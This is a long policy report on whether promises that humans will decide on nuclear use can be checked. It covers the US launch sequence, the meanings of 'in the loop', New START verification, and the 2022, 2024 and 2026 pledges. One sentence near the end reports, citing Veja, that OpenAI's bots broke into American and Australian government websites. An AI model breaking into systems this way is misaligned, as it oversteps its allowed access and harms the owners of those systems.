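# Checking the promise that humans will decide on nuclear use

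## How a launch decision is made and what checking it would involve

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their nuclear forces. As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 that people would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed a narrower version in 2024. Neither statement gave other countries a way to check it. Whether anyone could check depends on what happens between a sensor's first signal and a missile's launch, and on how states have tested one another's nuclear promises before.

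### From first warning to launch

The American system is the best documented. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers may counsel the president, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support this decision, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. These systems have to keep working during and after an attack and reach bombers, submarines and the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos across the Midwest.

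Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructed the launch sequence in *All the King's Weapons*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. The paper draws on official documents and interviews with former officials, including General C. Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear operations.

Planning for a launch decision begins years before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into instructions, and military planners choose targets, match weapons to them and put the resulting options through legal review. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. Planners keep revising the options, for example by removing a silo that Russia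 has dismantled. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security scholar Herbert Lin counts this planning among the plausible uses of machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Such software might work out the best flight path for a cruise missile. He considers these uses less risky because staff have time to review the output.

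In a surprise attack, there is no such time. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then judge how confident they are that missiles are coming. Five radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide a second reading, but they might not detect an ICBM until about ten minutes after its launch. The Pentagon wants both readings because radar and infrared work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not appear in the other.

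Machines already do much of this. Rana Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Warning is also the step where outsiders can most easily see the US military's interest in AI. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

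If the warning looks credible, officers open an emergency conference and bring in progressively more senior people until the president joins. In a massive attack they would probably connect him immediately. If he wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon command centre convenes a separate, formal decision conference. The president can choose an option from the black book, ask planners for a new one, or wait. Planners can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but they can't prepare a large one in the time available. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide after being notified, so he may have to choose before radars have confirmed what the satellites detected.

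AI would be used in this conference as decision support, meaning software that informs or advises the people who decide but does not give the order. It might summarise the warning data or rank possible responses. General Anthony Cotton, while he led Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop.

To give an order, the president identifies himself with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". The code shows the command centre that the caller is the president, but it does not unlock the weapons. Staff there convert his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. They could send it within a minute. Machines already generate the codes and encrypt and transmit the message, and software could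 also reroute messages around damaged links. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities" or the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decision.

In the last step, the crews compare the message with codes from a locked safe. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers and about 15 minutes. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew enters the plan number into a launch computer, which assigns the targets, and the officers turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. ICBMs can launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody can recall them after that. A specially equipped aircraft can also launch them if an attack disables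 the control centres on the ground.

At this point, AI could in principle execute an order without any crew. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision itself, and in every nuclear command system he knows of, the leader's order passes down through a chain of people.

The same chain applies when a president raises nuclear use unprompted, but without the deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was asking, and officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. How much judgement people in the chain can exercise depends heavily on how much time they have.

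Britain and France also leave the decision to one leader, the prime minister in Britain and the president in France. Their forces are far smaller, and neither country keeps missiles in silos. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and France on submarines and aircraft. Because their leaders do not risk losing land-based missiles within half an hour, they have less reason to fire on warning alone, and so less need for software that shortens the assessment by minutes.

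### What "in the loop" means

Governments describe the human role in this process with phrases from debates about autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* if the system can act by itself while a person watches and may stop it. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of a weapon with a human in the loop requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets".

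The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, has no glossary entry for "human in the loop". It defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, and a "human-supervised autonomous" weapon as one that selects and engages targets on its own while operators can intervene and end the engagement. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in the law and policy journal Just Security, roughly matches these to "in the loop" and "on the loop". The directive also does not require the US military to keep a human in the loop for conventional weapons, although Pentagon officials often cite such a requirement, as Michael Horowitz complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

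The United States did adopt the phrase for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026. But a definition written for a weapon and its target does not fit a launch sequence well. Lin points out that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch, and that nobody has settled whether it includes assessing early-warning data or drafting recommendations. For example, software at a warning centre might discard false tracks and show officers only what remains. The officers are in the loop for the reports, because they approve every one that goes to the president, but at best on the loop for the sorting that produced them.

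### What checking looks like when it works

Verification means collecting evidence that lets one state judge whether another is keeping a commitment. The fullest recent example is New START, the US-Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

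Each of those limits applied to something an inspector could count. The two governments regularly exchanged data on the number and status of their weapons and notified each other of changes. They also exhibited new types of missile. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensors, which are called "national technical means" in the treaty. Inspectors could visit nuclear bases at short notice, 18 times a year according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* New START was the first treaty that let them directly count the warheads on a missile (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). A commission met at least twice a year to deal with compliance questions.

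The parts depended on one another. The data exchange gave each side specific claims to test. Satellites could test the claims about silos, submarines and bombers, and an inspector could pick a missile at a base and check whether it carried the declared number of warheads. To cheat on a significant scale, either side would have had to keep false records that matched false hardware at every base an inspector might choose.

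The verification system stopped working before the treaty ended. Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When Washington tried to restart them in 2022, Moscow barred the inspectors, claiming that sanctions impeded Russian inspections in the United States, according to *Russia and US Enter a World With No Nuclear Limits* by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that Russia would respect the limits, but it stopped supplying data and attending the commission, and the United States withheld its own data in return.

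After inspections stopped, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's limits. But in three consecutive annual reports, it said that it could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit without inspections. Satellite images can show a silo but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, and President Donald Trump had said that if it expired he would "just do a better agreement". Nothing has replaced it. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

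Looser arrangements are more common than treaties like this one, and governments sometimes describe them as though they did the same job. A *transparency measure* is information that a state chooses to give about its forces or practices, whether or not others can check it. The unclassified account of nuclear employment guidance that the Pentagon must send to Congress works this way for foreign readers. Moscow can read it but cannot compare it with the secret original. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as a crisis hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of one rival misreading another. Its value depends on the state continuing to take it. China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026, although the two governments had discussed regular notification.

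Promises of human control are even weaker evidence. They are declaratory policy, meaning a state's public statements about when and how it would use nuclear weapons.

### Why a rule about who decides is harder to check

Lin thinks the New START approach cannot be applied to AI. Satellites can detect a state building silos and submarines, but AI development happens out of sight. On-site inspection would not help much either, because inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer to know what it is doing, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

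That conclusion may be too sweeping for the narrow promise that a person will decide. Some human steps in the launch sequence leave physical traces, such as a safe, a pair of key switches or a crew on duty, and a foreign visitor could in theory look at all of them. But seeing two officers with keys would establish only that a human route to launch exists, while the promise requires that there be no other route. The United States can already launch its silo missiles from the air as well, and an inspector who had seen only the underground control centre would not know that. This problem was rarely as serious under New START, because an undeclared missile is still a large object that has to be kept somewhere, whereas undeclared software can sit inside equipment that the inspector has already approved.

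Operating procedures are just as hard to observe. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In the field, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The hardware is the same in both cases and only the operating rules differ, so an inspector could not tell which description is true by taking the drone apart.

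Software and rules can also change quickly. A satellite can pass over a silo many times while it is being built, but a command staff could install new code or issue a new instruction overnight. A state might run its warning centre and launch crews as promised on the day of an inspection and then, in a crisis, switch on a tool that recommends or even transmits orders. New START could tolerate some delay between inspections because a few extra warheads would not have greatly changed the balance between two arsenals of that size. A promise about who decides has to hold during the few minutes when a leader is deciding, and no inspector will be present then.

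Inspectors also need a declaration to check. Under New START, each side first listed its own missiles, bombers and launchers in negotiated categories. No such list exists for AI in nuclear command, and Lin notes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in that system. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for these tools, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle of human control.

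## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) made their promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a three-page working paper dated 29 July 2022. They submitted it to the upcoming review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in New York. Russia and China, the other two of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, did not join the paper. The three governments undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". They described this as consistent with "long-standing policy".

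The pledge is the seventh of nine items in a list of risk-reduction measures, after promises to give leaders enough time in a crisis and to keep nuclear weapons under "persistent positive control". It does not mention AI, but American officials have since applied it to AI. Alexandra Bell (2024), then a deputy assistant secretary of state, called it a "clear red line with respect to the use of AI and automation" in her *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*. Read literally, it covers any automation, so using a simple timer to launch a missile would break it, just as using a language model would.

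Elsewhere in the paper, the three governments said they wanted arms control treaties that were "reciprocal and verifiable". They attached no such condition to human control, and they promised to support verification work only for disarmament.

In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, set up by Congress, recommended that states affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, that he suggested a similar statement in mid-2021 and that Defense Department officials found it "weird". He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because those officials had bigger things to worry about. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said that Britain and France adopted their versions after the American one. However,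 the posture review came out in October, three months after the joint paper. Both texts contain the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", so the American draft may have been written first even though it was published last.

### Control, involvement and "all actions critical to"

The three governments defined none of the terms in their pledge, including "control" and "involvement". A person can have one without the other. An officer who must approve a message before it goes out has control and is involved. An officer who watches a system act and could stop it has some control, but it is hard to say that he was involved if he never did anything. An officer who only reads the log the next morning had neither control nor involvement.

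The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the standard is loose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commander can meet it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. If lawyers read "involvement" the same way, a general who decided to switch on an automatic warning system might count as involved in everything it did afterwards. The word "control" makes that reading harder to defend, but does not exclude it.

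The pledge covers "all" critical actions, so its scope depends on what counts as "critical." A sensible test is whether the decision or the launch could have gone differently without the action. Under that test, removing the officers who judge how confident they are in a missile warning would plainly breach the pledge, but using software to schedule maintenance at a radar site would not.

Backup systems make the test harder to apply. The United States watches for missiles with both infrared satellites and radar, so its military could argue that neither reading is critical because the other would expose a mistake. It could then automate the assessment of each in turn without automating a "critical" action. That argument fails in a surprise attack, when the president may have to choose before radar detects anything. The governments have not said whether they judge how critical an action is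 by normal conditions or by the worst case, or who decides.

### "Informing"

By including the word "informing", the three governments extended the promise beyond the decision itself to the work done before it, which is where the US military most wants AI. A warning centre would plainly keep the promise if its software marked possible launches for officers who could look at the sensor readings and judge for themselves, but would plainly break it if the software alerted the president to an attack under way when no officer had assessed the data.

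It is harder to judge whether software that filters warning data meets the pledge. Officers would approve every report, but no person would have taken part in rejecting a particular missile track. The military could reply that engineers exercised control when they set the filter's rules. This is a fair defence of a fixed rule, such as ignoring anything below a certain speed, but a weaker one for machine learning, because the engineers may be unable to explain why the software rejected one track and kept another. Officers could regain some control if the system let them review discarded tracks, although a ten-minute warning would leave them little time to do so.

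Software that ranks strike options affects the president more directly. Vaddi imagines AI advising that a target no longer matters to the president's political aim, or that another weapon has already destroyed it. Software that wrote an option and presented it to the president without any planner examining it would plainly breach the pledge, but software that calculates flight paths for planners to review would not. It is unclear whether the pledge allows a tool that ranks options written and reviewed by people. People would have examined each option but not the ranking, and a president with a few minutes might look only at the first option.

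*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article from the Arms Control Association, warns that AI across the command system could create false confidence in the information that leaders rely on. Paul Dean defended the pledge as a State Department official in 2024. After moving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he told The Washington Post that keeping a human in the loop is not enough and that the question is "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making". The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the story as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The wording of the 2022 pledge can cover Dean's concern, because a tool that shapes what the president believes also informs the president's decision. But the governments did not say how much influence is too much, and a limit is hard to set because people tend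 to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### "Executing"

Automatic relay of an order already given is the easiest of the common examples to judge. The pledge is kept if the president has chosen an option and software encrypts the message, routes it around damaged links and delivers it unaltered to crews who then act on it. Software that sent or carried out a launch order no authorised person had given would breach the pledge.

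The relay becomes a problem if it carries the president's order directly to the missiles, with no officers to check the codes or turn the keys. The president would still have made the decision, and arguably would have controlled everything that followed. But turning the keys is surely critical to executing an order, and no person would be doing it. The pledge covers "all actions", which suggests this would be a breach, although a government that wanted such a system could argue that the president's order was enough human involvement.

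Software that authenticates an order in place of the crew raises a smaller version of this problem. The officers would still turn their keys, but they would rely on the software to determine whether the president had sent the message.

The word "executing" also needs a limit. A ballistic missile steers itself after launch, and nobody regards its guidance computer as a breach of the pledge. Weapons that choose their own targets would be different. Vaddi describes a future in which the president approves an overall option, and autonomous systems already in the region then find and strike targets without the president approving each one. He stresses that no US nuclear delivery system works this way now. McGuire would be comfortable ruling out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He thinks one could argue that they would add little to what missiles and crewed systems already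 provide, and that a ban would therefore be worth more than the weapons.

### "Sovereign decisions"

The plainest meaning of "sovereign" is that each state decides for itself, which excludes allies as well as machines from the decision. France gave an example at the 2026 NPT review conference, where it defended its offer of "forward deterrence" to some European partners. It told critics that the offer involved no sharing of the ultimate decision, its planning or its execution.

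The joint pledge does not specify which person decides. A president's successor, or a general to whom the president had delegated authority, could order a strike without breaching it, because a human would still have made a sovereign decision. Letting software choose to launch would plainly breach it.

A standing order is harder to judge. A leader might instruct a system in advance to retaliate if it detected nuclear explosions on the capital and lost contact with the government. He could say that a human had made the decision. But the machine would have to determine that the condition had been met, and that finding is critical to informing the decision. The pledge therefore seems to forbid such a system, but only because the governments included the word "informing". If they had promised only that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the leader's defence would still hold.

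The pledge also covers only decisions about "nuclear weapons employment". In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of a conversation about whether the military could use Anthropic's Claude model to help shoot down an incoming ICBM. Even a fully automatic interceptor would fall outside the pledge, since US missile defences carry no nuclear warheads. But the same warning data might also reach the president, in which case software that processed it for the interceptors could also inform a nuclear decision.

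### Narrower and wider national versions

The three governments have each restated the commitment, usually in different words. The Arms Control Association collected all the versions below except the Pentagon's statement to The Washington Post.

| Text | Key wording | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons, with no stages named |
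| Joint working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" | Informing and executing |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" | Informing and executing, for the president's decisions to start and end use |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
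| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" | Informing and executing, for the president's decisions to start or end use |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Notes the 2022 commitment | As in the joint paper |

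Britain's own version, from June, is the oldest. It applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the government was allowing for AI in those systems. A prime minister who made the final choice based on entirely automated warning could claim to have kept this promise. By joining the paper in July, Britain accepted a commitment that also covered the warning. The June version is still wider in one respect, because it applies at all times and to the weapons themselves, and so covers peacetime custody as well as decisions about use.

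The US posture review is stricter than the joint paper on the human role. It requires a human in the loop, so an officer who only supervises would not be enough. The requirement also applies "in all cases" and covers both starting and ending nuclear use. But it covers only decisions by the president, so a decision by a general acting on delegated authority would fall outside its wording.

McGuire reads the commitment more narrowly, as requiring only that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He is sure that once weapons are flying, leaders would delegate decisions, and that AI would probably be making many of them, "potentially even including employment decisions". His prediction may be realistic, but the posture review has no exception for a war already under way, and its promise covers decisions to end nuclear use, which can arise only during a war.

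The U.S. Congress left out the informing stage in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section protects safeguards on how the weapons work and how orders are validated and executed from AI. Congress also welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

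Congress, however, was clearer than the three governments about execution. Human action "in execution" of a decision has to come after the decision, so a relay from the president straight to the missiles would be very hard to justify. But the provision is weak, because Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise these safeguards, as a statement of policy, and provided no penalty.

The Pentagon's statement to The Washington Post is the narrowest version of the promise. A senior defence official said there was a human in the loop on decisions about "whether to employ" nuclear weapons, and that no policy under consideration would hand that decision to AI. This wording would be consistent with automated warning, automated ranking of options and automated launch once the president had chosen. It may have been shorthand, since the Trump administration told the newspaper that it meant to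 maintain the existing pledge.

The administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference brought back "informing and executing" but dropped "all actions critical to". This could widen the commitment, because the administration can no longer exclude an action by saying it isn't critical. It could also narrow the commitment, because one person in the process of informing the president might now be enough to meet it. The administration may have intended neither change.

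The Pentagon doesn't use "in the loop" consistently either. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the department's autonomous weapons directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive provides for weapons that people only supervise. If the department uses the phrase this loosely for conventional weapons, other governments can't assume it has the strict meaning for nuclear ones.

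The posture review's standing is also uncertain. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal successor and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That policy dates from 2018 and predates the human-in-the-loop sentence. Colby is instead leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Until that review appears, the administration's report to the NPT conference is the fullest current statement of its position.

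### What US officials want AI to do

The officials who defend the pledge would still allow AI in nuclear command. McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the commitment and expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and detection. Vaddi argues that combining intelligence a few minutes faster could give a president time to wait out an attack or choose something other than immediate retaliation. He also thinks that better targeting might let the United States threaten the same targets with fewer weapons. For example, planners who are unsure whether they can hit a mobile launcher in a forest may assign two or three warheads to it, which a fast autonomous conventional weapon might make unnecessary.

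General Cotton told an intelligence conference in 2024 that Strategic Command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to help modernise NC3 (TechSpot, 2024). He cited growing threats, a flood of sensor data and cybersecurity as reasons. He wanted AI to give leaders more "decision space", but said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". An executive at Northrop Grumman said AI could collate and present the data from NC3's many systems.

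Almost everything on these lists belongs to the informing stage, where the pledge is least clear. Cotton seemed aware of this when he called for research into the cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

Indirect integration may be the hardest of these to control. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon has used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. These uses are not part of nuclear command, but an intelligence summary written with a general-purpose model could reach the president's advisers in a crisis. An official could then truthfully say that no AI tool had been installed in the warning system, even though AI had helped to inform the decision.

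In 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", and officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed, at least for unclassified work. The 2022 pledge is a political commitment, not a law. The only statute in the table is section 1638, which does not mention informing a president's decision. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms therefore could not rely on the pledge to keep its model out of the information that reaches a president.

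American demand for fast software may also depend on strategy. Colby has said he wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Finding and striking mobile launchers quickly matters more for that mission than for any other. If he succeeds, commanders would have one less reason to automate targeting, but the pressure to speed up warning would remain.

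### What the governments have offered as evidence

None of the three governments offered a way to test the promise when they made it. In the same paper, they committed to transparency about nuclear "policy, doctrine, and budgeting", and what they have published since mostly fits that description.

The United States has disclosed the most. At the 2026 NPT conference, its delegation cited its national report, a voluntary side event to discuss the report, and the publication of the administration's national security and defence strategies as examples of transparency. It also pointed to the size of its nuclear stockpile, which it had disclosed as recently as September 2023. These disclosures are useful, but a warhead total does not show who assesses a missile warning. Bell also cited the fail-safe review, a congressionally ordered study of the safety and reliability of US nuclear weapons and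 related systems, as a step that states could take individually.

Congress could demand more, but section 1638 contains no reporting requirement, so the Pentagon does not have to tell lawmakers which AI tools it uses in NC3 or how it decides that a human role is sufficient. A separate council, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2014, oversees the leadership's command and communications system. Lawmakers set it up because they doubted the Pentagon's ability to prioritise modernisation, according to the Congressional Research Service. They did not create it to monitor automation.

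Proposals for the fiscal 2027 defence bill would add some reporting to Congress. The House Armed Services Committee wants a Pentagon report to describe the department's work to support arms control and risk reduction. The Senate committee wants a briefing on existing and potential nuclear and space risk-reduction measures involving Russia and China. As the Congressional Research Service described them in November 2026, neither proposal specifically covers human control. Any report would go to Congress first, and foreign governments would see only what the Pentagon chose to declassify.

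American officials also seem to lack a common method for judging the AI tools themselves. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, urged the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI in nuclear command, with Strategic Command and the department's digital and AI office leading the work. Without a common method, two offices could examine the same filtering software and disagree about whether a human was still in control.

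Britain has offered less. The Arms Control Association lists Britain's 2022 AI strategy, the joint paper, and Britain's endorsement of a declaration from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The United States and France also endorsed that declaration, which repeats the joint paper's wording almost exactly. All three are statements of what Britain will do or what states should do, and none explains how British systems work.

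According to the Arms Control Association, France noted the 2022 commitment in its national report, under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". An earlier report, which France (2025) submitted to the treaty's members in March of that year, ran to 38 pages. At the close of the 2026 conference, France cited its national report as a contribution to transparency. It also said that the five nuclear-weapon states had committed to a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks, and that it would chair their joint meetings from that summer.

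Those meetings have produced little so far on human control. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, proposed that all five states commit to keeping a human in the loop, along with measures such as notifying one another of missile launches. Bell reported a year later that the five states had not reached consensus. In May 2026 the State Department said there was no consensus on its newer proposals either, which included launch notification and crisis communications.

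The wider NPT membership had no more success. In 2022 the three governments had presented human control as one of the measures that a review conference could endorse. In *Analyse TNP 2026* (2026), ICAN France, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, compared drafts of the 2026 conference's final document and found that the last version had weakened the references to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to concerns about AI.

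## The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 and the Trump–Xi understanding of 2026

China had stayed out of the 2022 paper, and American officials spent the next two years seeking a similar commitment from it, including through Jake Sullivan's 2023 appeal to all five nuclear-weapon states and talks between the two presidents. Shortly before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House was interested in "limiting the role of AI in command and control of nuclear weapons", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The meeting produced no ban, but the presidents agreed that their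 officials would talk about the risks of AI.

Ordinary nuclear diplomacy was going no better. According to a 2024 press report, *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, the two governments briefly resumed official talks on nuclear arms that November, but the talks stalled and a senior American official publicly complained about China's responsiveness.

### From Geneva to Lima

Mid-level officials held the first US–China talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments had kept public expectations low, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore's RSIS. It suggested that later rounds could take up human control of nuclear weapons. The Americans seem to have privately hoped for more. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended, who said the Chinese delegation treated American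 worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. It also quotes Sullivan as saying that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at the South Korean summit on military AI endorsed a blueprint with a fuller version of the promise that repeated most of the 2022 wording. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing refused to make this commitment. The organisers had not invited Russia.

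Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House wrote in its summary of the meeting that both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's government included the same commitment in its own summary. The presidents did not sign a joint document, so the agreement consists of matching sentences in the two separate summaries.

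When reporters travelling with Biden asked Sullivan how Beijing had come to change its mind, he would not explain. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said, according to the White House transcript. "We had this agreement today." Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about a slower risk, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a simple proposition about human control was a good place.

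Sullivan classed the sentence as nuclear risk reduction, which he described as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished it from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. That helps explain why the sentence came without data exchanges or inspections. But risk reduction can include practical obligations, such as advance notice of missile launches, and the Lima sentence contains none.

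### Only "the decision to use"

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over everything critical to informing and executing a decision. At Lima the two presidents mentioned only the decision. Their wording therefore arguably allows fully automated warning and a relay that carries the leader's order to the missiles with no crew in between. It could also allow a standing order to retaliate, because the leader could say he had made the decision in advance.

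The Biden–Xi statement also uses a weaker verb. Washington, London and Paris undertook to maintain human control, whereas Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to maintain it. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already had such control, so neither had to change anything. The readout's next sentence, on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", sets no limit.

The sentence is in one respect stronger than it may appear, because it requires control of the decision, and an officer who was only present or consulted would not have that. Unlike the US posture review's wording, it would also apply to a general acting on authority delegated by the president.

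The agreement at Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments remained free to use AI in warning, planning and communications, which are all parts of nuclear command and control. Reporters who described the Geneva talks were wrong to write that both sides had agreed at Lima to keep AI out of command and control.

Nobody has established why Beijing accepted this version after declining the one in South Korea. Perhaps the Chinese military wanted to keep the option of automated warning. Or Beijing may have objected mainly to signing a text that the United States and its allies had shaped, rather than to its substance. Sullivan's remark about traps fits the second explanation a little better, but a government that feared a trap would also prefer the narrowest wording available.

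A year later Beijing set out its wider nuclear policy in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025), which repeated its long-standing pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers when China would use them, not who or what would decide. Taken at face value, though, it makes the Lima sentence's omission of "informing" more important. If China will fire only in response to a nuclear attack, then the main question for a Chinese leader is whether an attack has taken place, and the people or machines that answer it are doing the informing.

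### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

After Biden's term ended, nothing guaranteed that Washington would pursue the subject. Reporters in Lima had asked Sullivan whether he had assurances that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, and he had replied, "No, obviously not."

The Trump administration returned to the subject of AI with China, but with a different focus. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is meant for urgent contact about AI incidents. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, connects the concern about AI systems acting without supervision to cases in which OpenAI's bots broke into American and Australian government websites.

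The governments also announced a continuing dialogue, under different names. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The difference in names is minor, but the two accounts did not match even on what the leaders had created.

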